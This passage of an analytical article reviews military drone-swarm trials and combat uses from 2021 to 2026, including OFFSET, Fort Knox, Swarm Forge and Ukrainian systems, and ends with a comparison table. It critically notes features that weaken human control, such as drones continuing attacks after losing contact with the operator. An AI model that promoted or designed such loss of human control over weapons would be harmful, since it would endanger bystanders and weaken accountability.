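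Much of the support was needed because the drones' batteries ran down quickly. According to Brown and Adams, their Raytheon team's aircraft flew for 10 to 20 minutes on a charge. An aircraft used throughout a 3.5-hour run would therefore need between 10 and 20 battery changes, which the team did by hand. Another contractor, Sentien Robotics, brought a trailer that could store, launch and charge drones automatically. DARPA says it holds up to 80 drones, but Northrop's engineers found that its two landing pads would get congested if many drones had to leave at once. They thought it better suited to keeping a few in the air for a long time.

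Steinquest (2021), in *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, reports for the Army that expert engineers from the companies ran the swarms while soldiers watched. DARPA and the companies planned to have trained soldiers run them at an Army experiment in early 2022. John Watson, who ran training at Fort Campbell, estimated that reconnaissance of the site would normally take more than a company of soldiers, but only one soldier with a fully developed swarm. His estimate doesn't count the people needed to charge, carry and repair the vehicles.

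### What the OFFSET swarms did

The vehicles did coordinate. When the Raytheon commander ordered a building search, central software picked the nearest suitable aircraft, usually four for the walls and one for the roof. Each aircraft then planned its own route around the others. Northrop's vehicles bid for tasks and could pass messages directly to one another. In an earlier experiment, they were also tested with another company's auction system, which let vehicles that had lost direct contact with the operator take on tasks through neighbouring vehicles.

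Both designs still depended on one central component. Raytheon's vehicles all communicated through one base station, and buildings or trees could block the signal. Northrop's engineers admit that nobody can command the swarm if the program that turns the operator's orders into tasks fails. They planned to run the program on the vehicles instead.

DARPA's and the Army's accounts mention no jamming. Jamming would probably have done great damage, because Northrop's aircraft could not navigate without GPS, though its ground vehicles could. Raytheon's vehicles, which cost only $750 to $3,900 each, couldn't carry sensors good enough to spot and dodge one another in time, so they relied on GPS to avoid collisions outdoors. At the listed prices, the whole Raytheon fleet cost about $450,000 before extra sensors.

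The targets were printed tags, some of which had small transmitters that could disable a vehicle that came too close. C4ISRNET reports that Northrop's swarm detected about 600 of these "artifacts" in roughly 20 minutes. According to the company's paper, that run used 100 vehicles, not 174. The site had 1,901 different tags, so the swarm found at most about a third of them in that time. That is fast for a first look at 45 buildings, even with easily recognised tags.

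Northrop's swarm mostly did reconnaissance. Its ground vehicles couldn't determine their own positions precisely enough to enter buildings by themselves, and attempts to engage the mock enemy often failed because of sensor errors. Most of Raytheon's aircraft were back in the launch zone within 15 minutes on 16 November because the defences had disabled them, their batteries were low or they had finished their tasks. A "mobile medic" then revived the disabled aircraft under the rules of the exercise, but a real platoon would have lost them.

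Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies, their research partners and DARPA, which funded the work. But the Navy research centre that ran the scenario recorded the detections with its own software, which makes that number more trustworthy than a company's count. The papers also describe failures openly, which is a good reason to believe the successes they report.

### Eight aircraft in the British Army

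In September 2026 Britain's defence research laboratory, Dstl, announced that the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight aircraft. BlueBear, owned by the Swedish company Saab, and a group led by the American company Applied Intuition had built competing versions. Dstl says the technology could also suit ground vehicles and boats.

The trial is much smaller than OFFSET, but soldiers from the Army's trials group are flying the swarm. More experiments are due in 2026 and 2027. Dstl names only surveillance as a task, so no question about weapons has arisen yet.

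Dstl calls the demonstrations a first for Britain in "collective control", meaning that people command the aircraft as a group. It doesn't say how many operators and support staff the demonstrations needed, how the aircraft divided the work, or whether anyone jammed them. It also gives no performance figures and doesn't say which of the two versions did better. The Army may know these details, but a reader can conclude only that eight aircraft worked well enough for the Army to continue.

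The project builds on joint work under AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, though Dstl doesn't specify which work. The partnership's first trial of AI and autonomy was at Upavon in southern England in April 2023. British and Australian drones searched for military vehicles, and the teams exchanged recognition software between countries and retrained it while the drones were flying. More than 70 people took part. The governments presented this as a success in making different countries' systems work together, which is useful for a mixed fleet. But retraining the software in flight also means its errors could change during a mission, after a lawyer had reviewed it.

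A later AUKUS trial, in Australia in late 2023, subjected ground robots to electronic attack and false navigation signals, a kind of test that most swarm demonstrations lack.

### Three drones with live warheads

In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video from its Swarm Forge programme. The Polish technology site CHIP.pl reports that one operator supervised three small attack drones as they struck three separate targets with live warheads on an American range. Each drone runs Nemyx, software from the American company Auterion. According to The Straits Times, the operator selects a target and the software does the rest.

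CHIP.pl suggests this was probably the first documented lethal attack in which one person controlled several drones. Swarmer's software had reportedly let one person do the same in combat in Ukraine the previous year, so the claim holds at most for tests on a range.

A video of three hits doesn't show how many attempts came before them, how many people prepared the drones, or whether the drones communicated. Three drones that each attacked one stored target without communicating would look much the same on film. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says that the drones do exchange messages, attack in order of priority and take over a target when another drone is lost. This would be coordination, but Meier has a commercial interest in the claim because his company sells the software.

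Two of the advertised features also weaken human control. Auterion says each drone continues its task even after losing all contact with the operator, who then can't call it back. Automatic takeover may send a different drone from the one the operator approved. Neither feature is necessarily unlawful, but a buyer should ask whether the unit can switch them off and, if so, whether they were on in the video.

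At the time, Auterion expected the swarm software to enter combat in Ukraine within months and said that the US military might field it before the end of 2026. Its drones with simpler AI assistance were already in daily use in Ukraine, but that use is evidence only for the navigation and aiming software.

### Four ground vehicles at Fort Knox

DARPA's test at Fort Knox on 15 October 2026 gives the clearest public description of a human decision in one of these trials. Four driverless ground vehicles, three of them carrying a drone, went looking for targets after a simulated warning from satellite images. OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, a Spanish article based on the US Army's account, sets out the sequence:

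1. The operator assigned the mission to the group. To set a route, he only had to mark a grid over ground that the vehicles could cross.
2. One vehicle went ahead while three waited. Halfway up a hill it detected a possible target, stopped and waited for orders.
3. Two others moved up to cover it.
4. The operator approved the attack, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 275 metres away.
5. The last vehicle came forward as the first reached the top of the hill.

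The vehicles moved and detected and tracked targets by themselves. Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* that "they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger". Requiring a human order before a vehicle fires puts a human in the loop in the strict sense.

The quality of the operator's decision depends on what he could see. He saw each detection as an image cropped from the robot's camera footage. Cropping helps him look closely at the object, but it can also cut out a nearby house or bystander. He had one group to watch, with several colleagues in the room and about two dozen visitors behind the project, which is very different from handling six requests a minute in a firefight.

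The rocket was simulated, so it provides no evidence about accuracy. OKDIARIO notes that no figures have been published for hits, misses or response times, and neither article mentions jamming. It is also unclear whether the vehicles divided the scouting and covering roles among themselves or whether someone assigned them beforehand. The drone on the lead vehicle apparently stayed in its box, because Tom's Hardware describes only what it could have done in a real mission.

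The driving software has better evidence behind it than the teamwork. DARPA had developed it for about five years in a programme called RACER. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that in November 2025, soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment used vehicles with this software for long-range reconnaissance. The regiment played the enemy in a live exercise against another Army force, so the soldiers used the software against an opponent who was trying to beat them.

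DARPA scheduled another test for December 2026 to get soldiers' opinions. Their opinions would be more useful alongside the number of wrong detections and the time each approval took.

### Gaza in 2021

Israel is often credited with the first use of a drone swarm in combat. The Straits Times reports that the Israeli army used one in Gaza in 2021 to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets, but says it is unclear how the drones communicated with one another. In the summer of 2021, the Israeli press reported that one infantry company had carried out more than 30 such missions.

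Whether this was a swarm depends on that missing detail. It was one if the drones shared what they saw and divided the search area among themselves, but if several operators flew them side by side and an officer combined the pictures, it was a well-organised group of ordinary drones. The number of missions shows that the army found the method useful, but it could have been useful under either arrangement. Software's role in choosing targets is just as unclear. Until somebody publishes how the system worked, the case can't support any claim about how many drones one person can direct or who controlled the weapons.

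### Swarmer and Pasika in Ukraine

The best evidence from combat comes from Ukraine, where the groups of drones are small. In February 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, said that a dozen Ukrainian companies were working on swarms and that the first should enter service that year. In September, reports described Swarmer's first success, in which a single operator controlled one scout drone and two bombers. The Wall Street Journal reported that the unit involved had used the software more than 100 times, usually with three drones and at most with eight. Swarmer says it has tested the software with up to 25.

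The maker has flown 25 drones together in tests, but the unit had used at most eight, and soldiers chose three for ordinary missions. Three is the better planning figure for a platoon leader, at least until a unit that doesn't work for the company reports routine use of more.

Accounts of the human role in Swarmer's missions also differ. In the version given earlier, the operator sets a target zone, so he may have approved only an area. The Straits Times writes that he finds a target with the scout and the bombers engage it automatically, so a person has looked at the particular target. Both accounts could be true of different missions. The phrase "one operator in control" fits both equally well, although approving an area is a different decision from choosing a particular target.

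Pasika, from the Lviv company Sine Engineering, leaves more to the operator. The software handles a drone's radio, navigation and route. The drones fly to a set area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator tells them to strike targets he has identified. This relieves him of most of the flying. It is less certain that the drones fully coordinate, since avoiding each other while circling requires much less coordination than dividing up a job.

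In the Economist article reprinted by The Straits Times, a soldier of Ukraine's National Guard with the call sign Samosud says Pasika has been very effective against massed Russian assaults that individual drones might have been too slow to stop. He is a more credible source than the company because he uses the system instead of selling it, but his is a single account, and he gives neither a group size nor a failure rate.

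Front-line use is better evidence on the fourth question than any of the trials, because Russian forces routinely jam radio and GPS. But neither company has published how its groups perform when the links between the drones fail. Some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to be two or three years away, mainly because the radio networks that drones use to share data are hard to enlarge.

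Large numbers can also give a false impression of coordination. In March 2026 Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. The Straits Times says only that swarms may have played a role. That caution is right, because several hundred separate crews working to one timetable could produce the same attack, and an enemy on the ground could not tell the difference.

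### Chinese swarms

Chinese military claims are hard to check because they come mostly from state companies and state media. In June 2017, for example, the state-owned electronics company CETC reportedly flew 119 fixed-wing drones together. Readers can learn little from that number about how the drones coordinated or who supported them.

Academic work is easier to judge. *Swarm of micro flying robots in the wild* (*Science Robotics*, 2022), by Xin Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University, describes ten palm-sized drones that flew through a bamboo forest without GPS or a central computer directing them. Each drone used its camera to plan its own path, then sent that path to the others by radio so that they could avoid one another. The paper was peer-reviewed, and it provides stronger evidence of coordination than most military videos do. But nobody jammed the drones, and their task was to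 fly safely in a group, not to help soldiers fight.

### Forces reorganise around unmanned systems

Armed forces are reorganising before most of these questions are answered. Ryan notes in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* that Ukraine and Russia had already set up separate drone services when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026) writes in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is meant to get autonomous systems into use quickly across all the services. It would have its own staff and budget and would support the regional commands that run operations.

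The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet, and a team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to prepare it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a memo of 30 November that sets earlier deadlines. The team must consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and propose a commander to the president by 7 January. If Congress passes no law, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

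According to National Law Review, the president can create the command himself if he notifies Congress, but its four-star commander needs Senate approval, and its planned budget and buying powers may need a new law. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with less power to buy equipment. The Army is also setting up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and forming autonomous units in branches from armour to supply.

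For a platoon, the new career fields may matter more than the headquarters, because it now has to find its robot controller among its own riflemen. Hegseth wants each service to train specialists in unmanned systems and give them a career path.

The reorganisation also affects who evaluates future drone swarms. The Pentagon said in October that it would use competitions, exercises and combat use to decide which systems to expand and which to drop, according to Report's *US keen to establish Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027* (2026). These are a better basis for the decision than a manufacturer's video. But under the Senate's version, the command could run its own operational tests, so the organisation responsible for fielding drones quickly would also decide whether they work. Special units have long worked this way, and it can help them fix the problems soldiers report more quickly.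 It also gives the testers a reason to be lenient, at a time when the Pentagon's independent test office has lost most of its staff for land warfare.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "not stated" means that the accounts discussed above don't give the information.

| Case | Vehicles | People | Coordination | Links attacked | Who chose targets | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
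| OFFSET, Northrop (2021) | 174 real, at the same time | 13 or 14, including one operator | Yes, vehicles bid for tasks | No jamming mentioned | Commander, with printed tags as targets | Company and DARPA |
| OFFSET, Raytheon (2021) | 130 real and 30 simulated | One operator, perhaps two, plus support staff | Yes, mostly through central software | No jamming mentioned, but buildings blocked signals | Commander, with printed tags as targets | Company and its research partners |
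| AUKUS, Upavon (2023) | Not stated | More than 70 | Shared recognition software | Not stated | No attacks | The three governments |
| British Army (2026) | 8 | Not stated | Group control, no details | Not stated | No attacks mentioned | Government laboratory |
| Swarm Forge (2026) | 3 | One operator, others not stated | Yes, according to the maker | Not stated | Operator | Pentagon video and maker |
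| Fort Knox (2026) | 4 | One operator approving, others watching | Separate roles, unclear who assigned them | Not stated | Vehicles detected, operator approved | DARPA and the Army |
| Gaza (2021) | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear | Not stated | Not stated | Press |
| Swarmer, Ukraine | Usually 3, at most 8 in combat, 25 in tests | 3 for a three-drone mission | Yes, drones divide the attack | Likely, but no results published | Operator picks a target or a zone | Maker, a Ukrainian officer and press |
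| Pasika, Ukraine | Not stated | Not stated | Radio contact, division of tasks unclear | Likely, but no results published | Operator | Maker and one soldier |
| Zhejiang University (2022) | 10 | Not stated | Yes, without a central computer | No | No attacks | Researchers, in a reviewed journal |
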